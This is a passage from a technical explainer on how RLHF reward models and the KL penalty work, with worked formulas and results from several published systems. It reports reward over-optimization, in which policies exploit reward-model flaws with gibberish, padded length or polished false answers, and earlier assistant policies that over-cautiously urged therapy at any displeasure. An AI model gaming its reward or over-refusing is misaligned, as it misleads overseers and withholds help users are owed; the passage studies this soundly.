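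Newer work mostly uses the dataset to compare training methods, often with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and with GPT-4 instead of humans as the judge. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) uses this setup to test a reward model that changes during training. In *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* (2026), the supervised model beats the reference summaries 48.5% of the time, PPO 57.3%, DPO 61.2% and the paper's own method 68.1%. That paper counts 93,000 training comparisons, perhaps because it includes later batches that OpenAI collected mainly for evaluation. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) reports that PPO beats the supervised model 70.4% of the time, and 79.2% with an added step to correct unsatisfactory outputs.

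The basic result of 2020 holds up with different models and a judge that had no part in the training, which partly answers the objection about the labelers. The same studies suggest that PPO is no longer the best way to train on the comparisons. But a paper that introduces a method is weak evidence that the method is better, and GPT-4 may not rank methods as people would.

A small study outside Reddit gives some reason for caution. Harðarson, Loftsson and Ólafsson (2025), in *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization*, trained versions of a 1.3-billion-parameter model to summarize court rulings. The DPO version had the best ROUGE scores, and the PPO version scored no better than the supervised one. But an experienced attorney who ranked five models' summaries of 25 rulings put the PPO version first, just ahead of the supervised one, and the DPO version last.

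## The reward model: turning comparisons into a score

All six systems build the reward model in nearly the same way. Mistakes in its scores matter a great deal because reinforcement learning trains the policy on those scores rather than directly on the labelers' judgments.

### From language model to scorer

A reward model starts as a copy of a language model, since scoring a text well requires understanding it. The GPT-2 model of 2019 turns a text into a list of 1,280 numbers, which its final layer uses to compute a score for every possible next token. Ziegler and colleagues replaced this layer with one that multiplies each of the 1,280 numbers by a weight and adds up the results to produce a single number, the reward.

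The new layer's weights start out random, so the first scores are meaningless. Training on comparisons then adjusts both that layer and the network beneath it. Ziegler and colleagues went through the comparisons only once to avoid overfitting, where a network memorizes its training examples instead of learning a general pattern. Most later teams did the same.

Stiennon and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy depended partly on the order of the comparisons and the random starting weights of the new layer. So they trained three to ten models from different random starts and kept the one that did best on comparisons outside the training set.

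### From choices to a loss

Training needs a loss, a number that is high when the model's scores disagree with the labeler's choice. In 2019, labelers picked the best of four outputs, and the loss for one choice was

loss = −log [ e^r(x, y_b) / Σ_i e^r(x, y_i) ],

where x is the prompt, the y_i are the four outputs, y_b is the one the labeler picked and r is the reward model's score. The fraction is a softmax, which turns any set of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. (The formula printed in the paper lacks the minus sign. Minimizing it as printed would make the labelers' choices less likely.)

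Suppose the four outputs score 1, 0, 0 and −1, and the labeler picks the first. The exponentials are 2.72, 1, 1 and 0.37, which add up to 5.09. The model gave the labeler's choice a probability of 2.72/5.09, or 0.53, so the loss is −log 0.53, or 0.63. If the labeler had picked the fourth output, the probability would have been 0.07 and the loss 2.63. Training pushes the chosen output's score up and pushes each of the other three down in proportion to the probability the model gave it. A choice with a low probability under the model therefore changes the scores more than one with a high probability.

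In 2020, labelers chose between two summaries, and Stiennon and colleagues wrote the loss as

loss = −log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, other) ),

where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^−d) turns a difference in score into a probability. This is the 2019 loss with two options in place of four. If the preferred summary scores a and the other scores b, the softmax gives e^a/(e^a + e^b). Dividing the top and bottom by e^a gives 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)), which is σ(a − b).

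If two outputs score 1 and 0, the probability that the labeler chooses the first is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31 if they do. The first two outputs in the four-way example have probabilities of 0.53 and 0.20, so a labeler choosing only between them would also pick the first 73% of the time. Going from four options to two made each judgment simpler for the labeler but kept the same assumption about how scores relate to choices.

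Statisticians call this assumption the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper, and chess ratings use the same idea. The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often one will beat the other, just as the difference between two outputs' rewards predicts how often people will prefer one to the other. Bai and colleagues equate one point of reward with about 174 Elo points.

### What a score means

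Only differences between scores matter. Adding 100 to all four scores in the example would leave every probability unchanged, because the factor of e^100 cancels. The added amount could also vary from prompt to prompt without changing the loss, since labelers only compared outputs for the same prompt. So if a summary of one post scores 3 and a summary of another scores 2, the first is not necessarily better. The scores may be roughly comparable across prompts because one network produces them all, but the training does not guarantee it.

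For this reason, Bai and colleagues looked at differences between scores when they tested their reward models for gender bias. They scored short statements about 76 occupations, such as "The CEO was a lady," using different gendered terms. Swapping terms of the same gender, such as "gentleman" and "boyfriend," changed the score at least as much as swapping "mother" for "father." The test therefore gave no clear sign of a bias toward either gender.

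Since the comparisons don't fix a zero point, the teams set one. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with the answers InstructGPT's labelers had written. Ziegler and colleagues also rescaled the scores, so that the starting model's outputs had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They needed a stable scale because they refitted the reward model 19 times during a run, each time with a new random final layer. On this scale, the fixed reward of −1 for continuations without a period in the right place was one standard deviation below the starting model's average.

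Rescaling the scores changes the predicted probabilities, although adding a constant to every score does not. After the 2019 normalization, a one-point gap therefore no longer necessarily meant that the higher-scoring response had a 73% chance of being preferred. In WebGPT, a one-point gap did have that meaning, and Nakano and colleagues used it to interpret their results.

Bai and colleagues tested such predictions by grouping pairs of responses by the gap in their scores. For a reward model trained only on judgments of helpfulness, people chose the higher-scored response almost exactly as often as the formula predicts. A model trained on judgments of both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly underconfident, meaning that people agreed with it more often than its scores implied. This is reassuring for reinforcement learning, because a given gain in reward should then predictably increase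 how often people prefer the policy's responses. But the calibration holds only for text similar to the training data, and a strongly optimized policy can produce text unlike that data.

### How the later systems changed the training

The main differences between the six reward models are in the table below. Sizes are in parameters.

| System | Outputs judged together | Starting point | Largest reward model used to train or select outputs |
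|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 paper | 4, best one chosen | The policy's own starting model | 774 million |
| 2020 paper | 2 | Supervised summarizer | 6.7 billion |
| WebGPT | 2, ties allowed | Model trained to imitate human browsing | 175 billion |
| InstructGPT | 4 to 9, ranked | Supervised model | 6 billion |
| Anthropic's assistant | 2 | Pretrained model, further trained on public preference data | 52 billion |
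| Sparrow | Several, best one chosen, plus a random response | Chinchilla | 70 billion |

WebGPT's labelers could call two answers equally good. Nakano and colleagues counted a tie as half a win for each answer, which makes the loss −½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d), where d is the difference between the two scores. The loss is lowest when d is zero, so training on a tie moves the scores closer together.

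Anthropic instead left ties out. Its labelers marked how strongly they preferred a response, and Bai and colleagues dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. Stiennon and colleagues had found in 2020 that leaving out comparisons in which labelers had little confidence made the reward model worse, even though it learned less from them than from the others.

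InstructGPT collected more comparisons per prompt than the 2019 work by having labelers rank four to nine outputs. A ranking of K outputs contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four outputs give 6 pairs and nine give 36. In 2019, labelers picked the best of four outputs, which shows only that one output beats the other three.

These extra pairs caused a problem at first. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, each output appeared in up to eight separate training updates, and the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data. They solved this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together in the same update and averaging their losses:

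loss = −(1/number of pairs) · Σ log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, other) ).

This improved accuracy on new comparisons. It also took much less computation, because the model has to process each of the nine outputs only once to compute all 36 differences. Because of the averaging, a prompt with nine outputs counts no more than one with four.

Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for their 175-billion-parameter policy. The smaller model saved a lot of computing power and avoided the instability that sometimes occurred when training the largest reward models. That instability would also have affected PPO's value network, which started from the reward model's weights. The success of InstructGPT suggests that a reward model can be far smaller than the model it trains. This is consistent with a later finding by Swamy and colleagues that a small reward model picked the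 best summaries almost as well as a large one.

Anthropic kept the pairwise comparisons but added a training stage. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, first trained the reward model on public data that already contains judgments of quality, then on a smaller set of comparisons collected to train it. The public data came from Stack Exchange, where users vote on answers, from Reddit, and from Wikipedia edits that editors had marked as vandalism and quickly reverted.

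To test the extra stage, they compared reward models with and without it on the 2020 summary comparisons and on six tests of common sense and ethics. With only 500 or 5,000 training pairs, large models that had gone through this stage were clearly more accurate on average. This makes sense, because the network has already learned what a good answer looks like in general, so the expensive human comparisons only have to teach it what these labelers want.

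Askell and colleagues also found that learning from comparisons worked much better than imitating good examples when quality was a matter of degree, as it is with summaries. The two methods did about equally well on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests.

For Sparrow, Glaese and colleagues returned to a softmax over several responses, with three additions. The first was a distractor, a response taken at random from another comparison, which the reward model had to score below the labeler's choice. The other responses were all attempts to answer the question, so without distractors the model would have seen few fluent but off-topic answers.

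They also trained the model to predict whether raters would find an answer plausible and supported by its evidence, and pushed the scores below zero when raters marked every response in a comparison as poor. An ordinary comparison can't convey this because the loss is the same whether raters choose the best of four bad answers or the best of four good ones. Sparrow also had a separate model for detecting broken rules.

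### How accurate the scores are

Reward models become more accurate with more comparisons and more parameters. Stiennon and colleagues trained seven models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy on new comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and each doubling of model size raised it by about 1.8. Over the full ranges, data added roughly 3 points and size added 11.

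In WebGPT, doubling the comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.8 points, while doubling the parameters raised it by only about 0.4. One plausible reason data helped more is that WebGPT had much larger models and only about 16,000 training comparisons, so data was scarcer relative to model size. But the two tasks are very different, and Nakano and colleagues describe their trends for model size as noisy, so neither pair of figures establishes a general rule.

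Reward model accuracy is often only around 70%, where guessing would give 50%, but people also disagree about which output is better. On summaries from the smaller supervised model of 2020, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model matched labelers' choices 71% of the time, and labelers matched each other 69% of the time. The reward model matched the researchers' choices 78% of the time, the same as an individual labeler, while the majority choice of several labelers matched them 84% of the time.

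Comparisons get harder as the policy improves, because the two outputs are more often of similar quality. When both summaries came from the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback, the reward model agreed with labelers only 62% of the time, and labelers agreed with each other about 60% of the time. Bai and colleagues also saw accuracy fall on pairs in which both responses scored highly. They add that such responses were rare in their data, so the reward model had few to learn from. Further training against the same reward model should therefore bring diminishing gains.

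The reward models learned more than the habits of particular labelers. Ouyang and colleagues divided InstructGPT's labelers into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% for the new labelers and 72.4% for the labelers in the four training groups. The 2020 reward model also worked on news articles, although it was trained only on Reddit posts. It matched labelers' choices 66.5% of the time, almost exactly as often as labelers matched each other.

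### What the scores miss

Agreement rates don't show what a reward model responds to, so Stiennon and colleagues also tested theirs on altered summaries. In one test they swapped the roles of the people in a summary, which changed the story but kept nearly all the words. The 6.7-billion-parameter model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. This is a good result, because a measure that counts shared words, like ROUGE, would give both versions nearly the same score.

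In another test, labelers made small edits to improve existing summaries. The reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, and other labelers who didn't know which version was edited preferred it 84.1% of the time. Changing "loved" to "liked" in a summary about a girl who chose someone else raised the score by 0.82, which corresponds to a 69% chance that the edited version is preferred. But the model also made mistakes. One summary of a story about a tarantula picture and a smashed phone said the writer had lost "a good friend." A labeler corrected this to say the writer had lost a phone, and the score fell by 0.64.

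The reward model's clearest bias was toward longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. (The appendix gives a smaller gap, 66.0% against 76.2%.) When the improved version was longer, the model scored it higher about 89% of the time, matching people's preferences. Labelers already tended to like longer summaries, and the reward model exaggerated this preference. Training a policy on its scores therefore further rewarded writing as much as the task allowed.

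Some of the other errors were odder:

- The 6.7-billion-parameter model scored a post's title above the same title repeated twice only 58% of the time. The 1.3-billion-parameter model managed 85%, so size did not help here.
- Adding "What should I do?" to summaries of embarrassing stories, whose writers weren't asking for advice, raised the smaller model's score about two thirds of the time. The larger model made this mistake in only about a quarter of cases. Most of the training posts were about relationships and many did ask for advice, so the phrase had probably become a sign of a good summary.
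- When the researchers shuffled the first three sentences of a post, the larger model still scored the shuffled version higher about a quarter of the time.

A more serious weakness of Anthropic's reward models was that they could confidently score a polished but misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance. Bai and colleagues tested the models on pairs of responses written to measure helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The largest model picked the better response 86% of the time, above the average human score of 75% that another research group had reported. But it was confidently wrong in three cases, and it made this same mistake in all three.

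In the worst case, the reward models strongly favored a false answer to a user who asked how US presidential elections work. That answer claims to have done a Google search and explains the Electoral College at length, but says there are 270 electors and that a candidate needs at least 250 of them. There are 538 electors, and a candidate needs 270 to win. The better response apologizes, says it doesn't know and suggests a Google search.

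Bai and colleagues point out that researchers wrote this answer, while the reward models had trained only on text from language models. The answer may have been unlike anything in the training data. The labelers' judgments could also be the cause. Anthropic had told them that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to check many facts, and they often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. If labelers prefer answers that look well researched, a reward model that accurately predicts their choices will give those answers higher scores, and more comparisons of the same kind would not fix this.

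Sparrow may have had a similar problem. Many of the people who chose between its responses had never done the task of finding broken rules, so they may have picked rule-breaking responses without realizing it. Glaese and colleagues suggest this as one reason training failed to stop Sparrow from, for example, giving medical advice.

### Separate and shared networks

The reward model and the policy usually start from the same or similar language models, so they can be combined into one network with two final layers. Ziegler and colleagues tried this several times. They hoped that training the network to write would also make it better at judging, which might keep the reward model strong enough that the policy could not exploit its errors. Sharing would also save computing power, since one pass through the network could serve both purposes.

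Using a single network as both policy and reward model did not work because the policy trained on far more episodes than there were human judgments. To keep the network good at judging while the policy trained, the team had to train it on the same judgments many times, and the reward model overfitted. They therefore used two separate networks.

Sparrow's partly shared network avoids this problem. Glaese and colleagues froze the first 64 layers of Chinchilla and trained only the last 16, with a separate copy for each model. During reinforcement learning, the policy, the reference model and three reward models all shared the frozen layers. DeepMind called this design a "hydra".

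Because the shared layers never change, training the policy can't damage the reward models, and the imbalance in data no longer matters. But the reward models also learn nothing from the policy's training, so the benefit Ziegler and colleagues had hoped for is lost. Sparrow's design mainly saves memory, which is important when each full model has 70 billion parameters.

### Newer sources of reward

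Researchers still train reward models that output a single number, as in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*. But since 2025, developers have increasingly used other kinds of reward alongside or instead of these models.

For math and programming, a program can often check the answer directly. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its R1-Zero model this way, checking final answers to math problems against known solutions and running code against tests. DeepSeek avoided a learned reward model for this training because the policy might learn to exploit it. For the finished R1 model, it still used learned reward models to judge helpfulness and harmlessness on general requests, which have no answer key.

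A reward model can also write out its judgment before giving a score. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, trained a model to write principles suited to the request, criticize the responses and then rate them. Sampling several judgments and combining the ratings made the result more accurate. Such a model can use more computation on a hard case, while a scalar reward model always makes one pass. That could help with errors like the one about the Electoral College, where the false answer contradicts well-known facts. But the written reasons may still be wrong, and producing them for every output is much slower.

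Rubrics divide the judgment into smaller questions. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues gave each prompt its own list of criteria, such as facts that a good medical answer should include. A language model checked the response against the list, and the results became the reward. This makes it easier to see why a response scored well, and a longer answer doesn't score higher unless the criteria reward length. But the model applying the rubric can also make mistakes, and its own training usually includes human comparisons.

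## The KL penalty: keeping the policy near its starting point

All six systems use a KL penalty to keep the policy close to a frozen reference model. Developers have set the penalty at very different strengths, and some recent training runs leave it out.

### The formula

For each output, Ziegler and colleagues used the reward

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)],

where x is the prompt, y is the output and r is the reward model's score. The policy gives the output the probability π(y|x), the reference model gives it ρ(y|x), and the coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the policy has become ten times as likely as the reference model to write a certain summary. The natural logarithm of 10 is 2.3, so with β at 0.1 the summary loses 0.23 points. When the policy has become less likely to write something, the logarithm is negative and the output earns a bonus.

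The average of this log ratio over the policy's own outputs is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model:

KL(π, ρ) = Σ π(y|x) log[π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)],

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. It is zero when the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. For a sense of scale, take the simple procedure of sampling n outputs and keeping the best one. Stiennon and colleagues give its divergence from the original model as log n − (n − 1)/n. Keeping the best of 64 outputs is therefore a move of about 3.2 nats, and keeping the best of 2,048 is a move of 6.6.

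An output's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log ratio is the sum of the tokens' log ratios. The WebGPT and InstructGPT papers describe the penalty as applying at each token, which leaves the total unchanged but gives the algorithm information about where in the text the policy drifted. The sum also grows with length. A divergence of 10 nats is 0.42 nats per token in a 24-token story continuation but only 0.08 in a 128-token chat response.

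### Where the penalty came from and what it is for

Ziegler and colleagues took the idea from Natasha Jaques and colleagues. *Sequence Tutor* (2017) started with a network that had learned to write melodies by predicting the next note. It trained the network further with rewards for following rules of music theory and a penalty for departing from the original network's predictions, so that the tunes would obey the rules and still resemble real music. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019) applied the method to chatbots, with rewards based on signs of people's reactions in recorded conversations, such as the sentiment of their replies.

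Both papers used versions of Q-learning, which estimates how much future reward each possible next step will bring. The 2019 OpenAI team kept the penalty but used PPO to train a much larger pretrained model, with a reward learned from explicit comparisons.

Ziegler and colleagues give three purposes for the penalty. It keeps the policy's outputs varied and within the range where the reward model's scores are valid. In the story tasks, it also keeps the text coherent and on topic, which was needed because the labelers judged only style. Stiennon and colleagues repeat the first two purposes. They needed the third less because their labelers judged whole summaries, including how well the text read.

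Splitting the divergence into two parts shows how one number can do several jobs:

KL(π, ρ) = −H(π) − Σ π(y|x) log ρ(y|x).

H(π) is the policy's entropy, which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many outputs. A policy that always gives the same answer has an entropy of zero, so its penalty is larger. The other part of the penalty is large when the policy writes text the reference model would almost never write. Reinforcement learning often uses an "entropy bonus" to encourage variety, but that bonus includes only the entropy part.

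### The best policy under the penalty

The formula for the best policy, which Ziegler and colleagues used to check their 2019 training, follows from the definition of R. For a given prompt, let Z be the sum of ρ(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) over all possible outputs, and define

π*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z.

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

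r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x)/ρ(y|x)] + β log Z.

Putting this expression for r into the average of R over the policy's outputs leaves

average R = β log Z − β KL(π, π*).

Training the policy can't change the first term, because Z depends only on the reference model, the reward and β. The divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*. The average is therefore highest when π equals π*.

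In a simple example, a prompt has two possible outputs. The reference model writes the first with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2, and the reward model scores them 0 and 1. With β at 0.5, the weights are 0.8 · e^0 = 0.8 and 0.2 · e^2 = 1.48. Dividing each weight by their sum gives the best policy's probabilities, 0.35 and 0.65. The KL divergence of this policy from the reference model is 0.47 nats.

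The table compares this policy with two others, one that stays at the starting point and one that always writes the better output.

| Policy | Average reward | KL (nats) | Penalty at β = 0.5 | Penalized reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model (0.8, 0.2) | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Best policy (0.35, 0.65) | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Always the second output (0, 1) | 1.00 | 1.61 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

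Always writing the better output is no improvement over not training, because the penalty cancels the gain. At the optimum, both outputs have the same penalized reward of 0.41. The worse output scores 0 and gets a bonus of 0.41 because it has become rarer, while the better output scores 1 and loses 0.59 because it has become more common. Shifting probability further toward either output would therefore gain nothing.

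With a weaker penalty, where β is 0.05, the policy almost always writes the second output. That output's weight is 0.2 · e^20, or about 97 million, and the first output's probability falls to less than one in 100 million. The divergence is still only 1.61 nats, because the second output was fairly likely to begin with. The penalty for always writing one output is β times the negative logarithm of that output's original probability, which is small for an ordinary sentence and huge for nonsense. If the reference model gave each token of a 24-token string a probability of one in 100,000, always writing that string would produce a divergence of 276 nats.

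A larger β is safer, but it also holds back improvements that people would want, because the penalty depends only on how unlikely an output was at the start, not on whether it is good.

### How Direct Preference Optimization uses the same formula

DPO, which trains the policy directly on comparisons, starts from the expression for r above. Ordinarily, the reward comes first and the best policy follows from it. DPO runs the relation in the other direction and treats any policy as the best one for some reward, namely

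r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)] + β log Z.

Nobody can compute Z for real text, since it is a sum over every possible output. But the Bradley–Terry loss for reward models uses only the difference between the scores of two outputs for the same prompt, and β log Z is the same for both. It cancels, which leaves

loss = −log σ( β log[π(preferred)/ρ(preferred)] − β log[π(other)/ρ(other)] ).

This is the reward model's loss with the policy's own log ratios in place of the scores. Minimizing it on the comparisons raises the preferred output's probability relative to the other's, compared with the reference model. In the two-output example, the log ratios are −0.82 and 1.18, which differ by 2. Multiplying that difference by β = 0.5 gives the original reward gap of 1.

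DPO therefore keeps both the reference model and β, even though it drops the penalty as a separate term. Reinforcement learning penalizes drift on text the current policy generates. DPO computes log ratios only for the outputs in the comparison data, so it does not directly check how the probabilities of other outputs change. The two methods have the same ideal solution, but in practice, with limited data, they can produce quite different policies.

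### What happens without it

Ziegler and colleagues showed the need for the penalty in the story task where a classifier of Amazon reviews supplied the reward. Without a penalty, the policy's average score was about 8, equivalent to a 99.97% probability from the classifier that the text was positive. The text was gibberish that began with an exclamation mark and continued with phrases like "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily." The samples began with the same words for all three story excerpts, even though one excerpt was about love and another about an exploding aircraft.

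They then tried an entropy bonus instead of the KL penalty. The outputs varied more but were still gibberish, with fragments such as "Love this ride instantly" and stray names like Liam and Chloe. The average score was again about 8. Variety alone was not enough, and training also had to favor English text that was likely under the reference model. The demonstration used one classifier and one small task, but the effect is so large that more runs would hardly change the conclusion.

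Harðarson and colleagues ran into a similar failure in 2025 with a learned reward model for Icelandic legal summaries. In their early attempts, the policy quickly learned to produce empty lines, random characters and incomplete word endings, which scored well, and its KL divergence rose sharply. They fixed this by rescaling the rewards to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which made training stable but slow. Dividing every reward by some number has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying β by that number, so if the raw scores were widely spread, rescaling them made the penalty stronger.

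A bug in 2019 showed the effect of the KL penalty separately from that of the reward. A change to OpenAI's code reversed the sign of the reward, so training favored the continuations people would like least. This would normally have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the combined result still kept the policy close to natural language. Because labelers gave sexually explicit text very low ratings, the model soon wrote only fluent, sexually explicit text, however innocent the excerpt.

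The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after training finished. They suggested a mechanism like Toyota's andon cord, which lets any worker on an assembly line stop production, so that any labeler could halt a training run. Anthropic's team later cited the accident as a warning that someone could deliberately turn training for harmlessness into training for harm. A KL penalty would not prevent that, because it keeps text close to what the reference model might write, and a model trained on the internet can write much that people don't want.

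The penalty also didn't stop the 2019 models from copying sentences into their summaries. Once a language model has copied the first few words of a sentence, it often gives the next word a high probability, so copying whole sentences probably added little to the penalty. The penalty works well against nonsense but poorly against fluent text that exploits a flaw in the reward.

### When more optimization makes the text worse

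A policy can get worse long before it produces obvious gibberish. Stiennon and colleagues tested this in 2020 by training a range of policies against an earlier version of their reward model, using a different β for each policy. Labelers then compared the policies' summaries with the human-written references.

With light optimization, labelers liked the summaries better than before. With more, their preference leveled off and then fell, even though the reward model predicted further gains. With the most optimization, the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with people's preferences. This is over-optimization, in which the policy raises its score further by producing outputs that the reward model overrates.

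Stiennon and colleagues include summaries from a policy that had moved about 250 nats from the supervised model. They describe them as long, poor and full of idiosyncrasies, although the summaries still give the rough gist of the post. This failure is far less dramatic than the 2019 gibberish, and someone watching only the reward would not have noticed it.

KL divergence is also an imperfect measure of the danger. Stiennon and colleagues compared PPO with picking the highest-scoring of many summaries. At the same average reward, the two methods gave summaries of similar quality, but the PPO policy was farther from the supervised model. Some of its drift must therefore have been in features of the text that had little effect on the score or on people's judgments. The same limit of, say, 10 nats would restrict the two methods very differently.

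Human evaluations at many points in training are slow and expensive, so Bai and colleagues also tested for over-optimization without new labels. They split Anthropic's comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained the policy against one reward model and used the other only to check its progress, like a held-out test set. They repeated this for policies of seven sizes.

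The reward model used for training and the independent one at first gave the policy closely matching scores. After about 150,000 training samples, the training reward model gave higher scores than the independent one. Larger reward models were less prone to this divergence. Small policies trained against equally small reward models eventually received poor scores from the 52-billion-parameter reward model.

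The test can only detect errors that the two reward models don't share. If labelers in both halves preferred confident answers with false details, both models would score those answers highly and the scores would still agree. Bai and colleagues call the experiments inconclusive for this reason. The point where the scores separate is therefore best read as the latest point at which over-optimization could have begun.

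People also compared versions of the final assistant from different stages of training. They preferred the later versions, but by much less than the reward model had predicted. Much of this gap came from a difference in the conversations. During training, the policy wrote one response at the end of an existing dialogue, while in the test each step of the dialogue came from one of the two models being compared. Over-optimization may explain some of the rest, so the whole gap overstates its effect.

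In a more recognizable example, from an earlier version of the assistant, many policies answered every remotely sensitive message with the same exaggerated response, such as advising users to seek therapy when they expressed any displeasure at all. Bai and colleagues think these policies were over-optimized for harmlessness and under-optimized for helpfulness. Each response is good English, so the problem is apparent only from the constant repetition.

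### Reward and the square root of KL

In the same experiments, Bai and colleagues noticed that the reward rose almost linearly with the square root of the KL divergence for much of training in all their runs. The plotted lines for policies of different sizes were roughly parallel.

They explain it with a series expansion. For a small change in the policy, the reward changes in proportion to that change, since nobody has yet optimized the starting model for that reward. The KL divergence is at its minimum of zero at the starting point, so it grows with the square of the policy change. The change in reward is therefore proportional to the square root of the KL divergence.

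The two-output example shows the same thing. Moving 0.05 of probability from the worse output to the better one raises the average reward by 0.05 and produces a divergence of 0.0074 nats. Moving 0.1 instead doubles the gain in reward but nearly quadruples the divergence, to 0.028 nats.

If this relation holds, each further gain in reward takes the policy farther from its starting point than the last one did. It also shows how β affects the distance. If the reward rises by a points for each unit of √KL, the penalized reward is

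a√KL − β · KL,

which is highest when √KL = a/(2β). Halving β therefore lets the policy move four times as far before the penalty stops it, provided that the line stays straight for that long and that training continues to the optimum.

Bai and colleagues suggested several uses for the relation, including predicting a large model's results from a small model's training. They also conjectured that training only brings out behavior the model already had while the line is straight, and that new skills would appear as a departure from the straight line. The straight line alone is weak evidence for this, since the expansion applies to any small change in behavior.

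Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton fitted formulas to the curve in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They replaced the human labelers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and trained smaller reward models on its choices. They could then optimize a policy against a small model and use the large model's score as the "true" reward at every point. The true reward roughly followed d(a − b·d) when they picked the best of n outputs and d(a − b·log d) when they used reinforcement learning, where d is √KL and the values of a and b differ between the two cases. Both curves rise and then fall, and the fall was less severe with larger reward models.

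Gao, Schulman and Hilton's most awkward finding for the recipe is that, at a given KL divergence, adding the penalty raised the small reward model's score but did not measurably raise the true reward. The penalty worked much like stopping training early. They warned that this result might depend heavily on their training settings, and it comes from a setup in which one network replaces all human judgment. Still, it gives a plausible reason why a team that monitors training closely and stops in time might need very little penalty.

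### Settings and reference models

The coefficient and the reference model varied between systems. The table gives the settings for five training runs and the points a policy loses by moving 10 nats from its reference model.

| Training run | Reference model | β | Cost of 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, Reddit summaries | Model before reinforcement learning | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| 2019, news summaries | Model before reinforcement learning | 0.1 | 1.0 |
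| 2020 paper | Supervised summarizer | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| InstructGPT | Supervised model | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Anthropic's assistant | Pretrained model with a built-in prompt | 0.001 | 0.01 |

WebGPT's penalty measures drift from the model trained to imitate human browsing, and Sparrow's from its initial teacher model.

For the 2019 story tasks, Ziegler and colleagues set a target for the KL divergence instead of fixing β. Runs with the same β but different random starts had sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model, which made them hard to compare. The team therefore adjusted β during training with a simple controller:

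e_t = clip( (KL(π_t, ρ) − KL_target)/KL_target, −0.2, 0.2 )

β_(t+1) = β_t (1 + 0.1 · e_t).

The error e_t is the relative distance from the target, clipped to between −0.2 and 0.2. With a target of 10 nats and a current value of 11, the error is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. At 15 nats the error would be 0.5, but the clip reduces it to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. At that rate β would double in about 35 steps. The targets were 10 nats for cheerful continuations and 6 for descriptive ones.

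A KL target makes runs comparable, but it also makes the policy move that far from the reference model, because the controller weakens the penalty whenever the policy is closer than the target. In a test with the review classifier, letting the policy move further increased the reward but made the text less natural, so the right target depends on how the samples read.

The 2019 reference model also differed slightly from plain GPT-2. Ziegler and colleagues set its temperature below 1, which makes likely tokens even more likely. They used 0.7 for the story tasks and Reddit and 0.5 for news. The penalty therefore pulled the policy toward a model with less varied output than the original GPT-2.

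The choice of reference model determines which behavior the penalty preserves. In the 2019 story experiments, the reference was a model trained on books, so staying close to it meant writing ordinary fiction. In 2020 it was a model that already wrote summaries of the right length, so staying close meant continuing to summarize. InstructGPT used a model trained on answers that labelers had written. All three models already showed more of the wanted behavior than plain GPT-2, so the policy had less to learn from the reward, and drifting from the reference was more likely to make it worse.

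Bai and colleagues got a similar starting point without human demonstrations, using a technique called context distillation. They put a long prompt of example conversations before various texts, recorded a pretrained model's predictions, and trained the model to make the same predictions without the prompt. The resulting model behaved as if the prompt were always there. Reinforcement learning started from this model, and the penalty measured how far the policy drifted from it.

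The difference between 0.05 and 0.001 is large in practice. The 2020 scores and Anthropic's are both on the scale where a one-point gap means a 73% preference, so the two can be compared. At β = 0.05, a move of 10 nats costs half a point. To make up for it, the policy's average reward must rise by as much as separates two outputs when people prefer the better one 62% of the time. At 0.001 it needs a gain of only 0.01 points, which corresponds to a preference of 50.25%. (The 2019 scores are in standard deviations of the starting model's scores, so their costs don't translate in this way.)

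Suppose, for illustration, that each unit of √KL adds half a point of reward. With a β of 0.05, the penalty would outweigh further gains in reward beyond 25 nats, while with a β of 0.001 this would not happen until 62,500. Anthropic's policies typically stayed below 100 nats, so at a β of 0.001 the penalty typically subtracted no more than about 0.1 points. Bai and colleagues said that it probably had very little effect during most of training and "might actually be wholly unnecessary."

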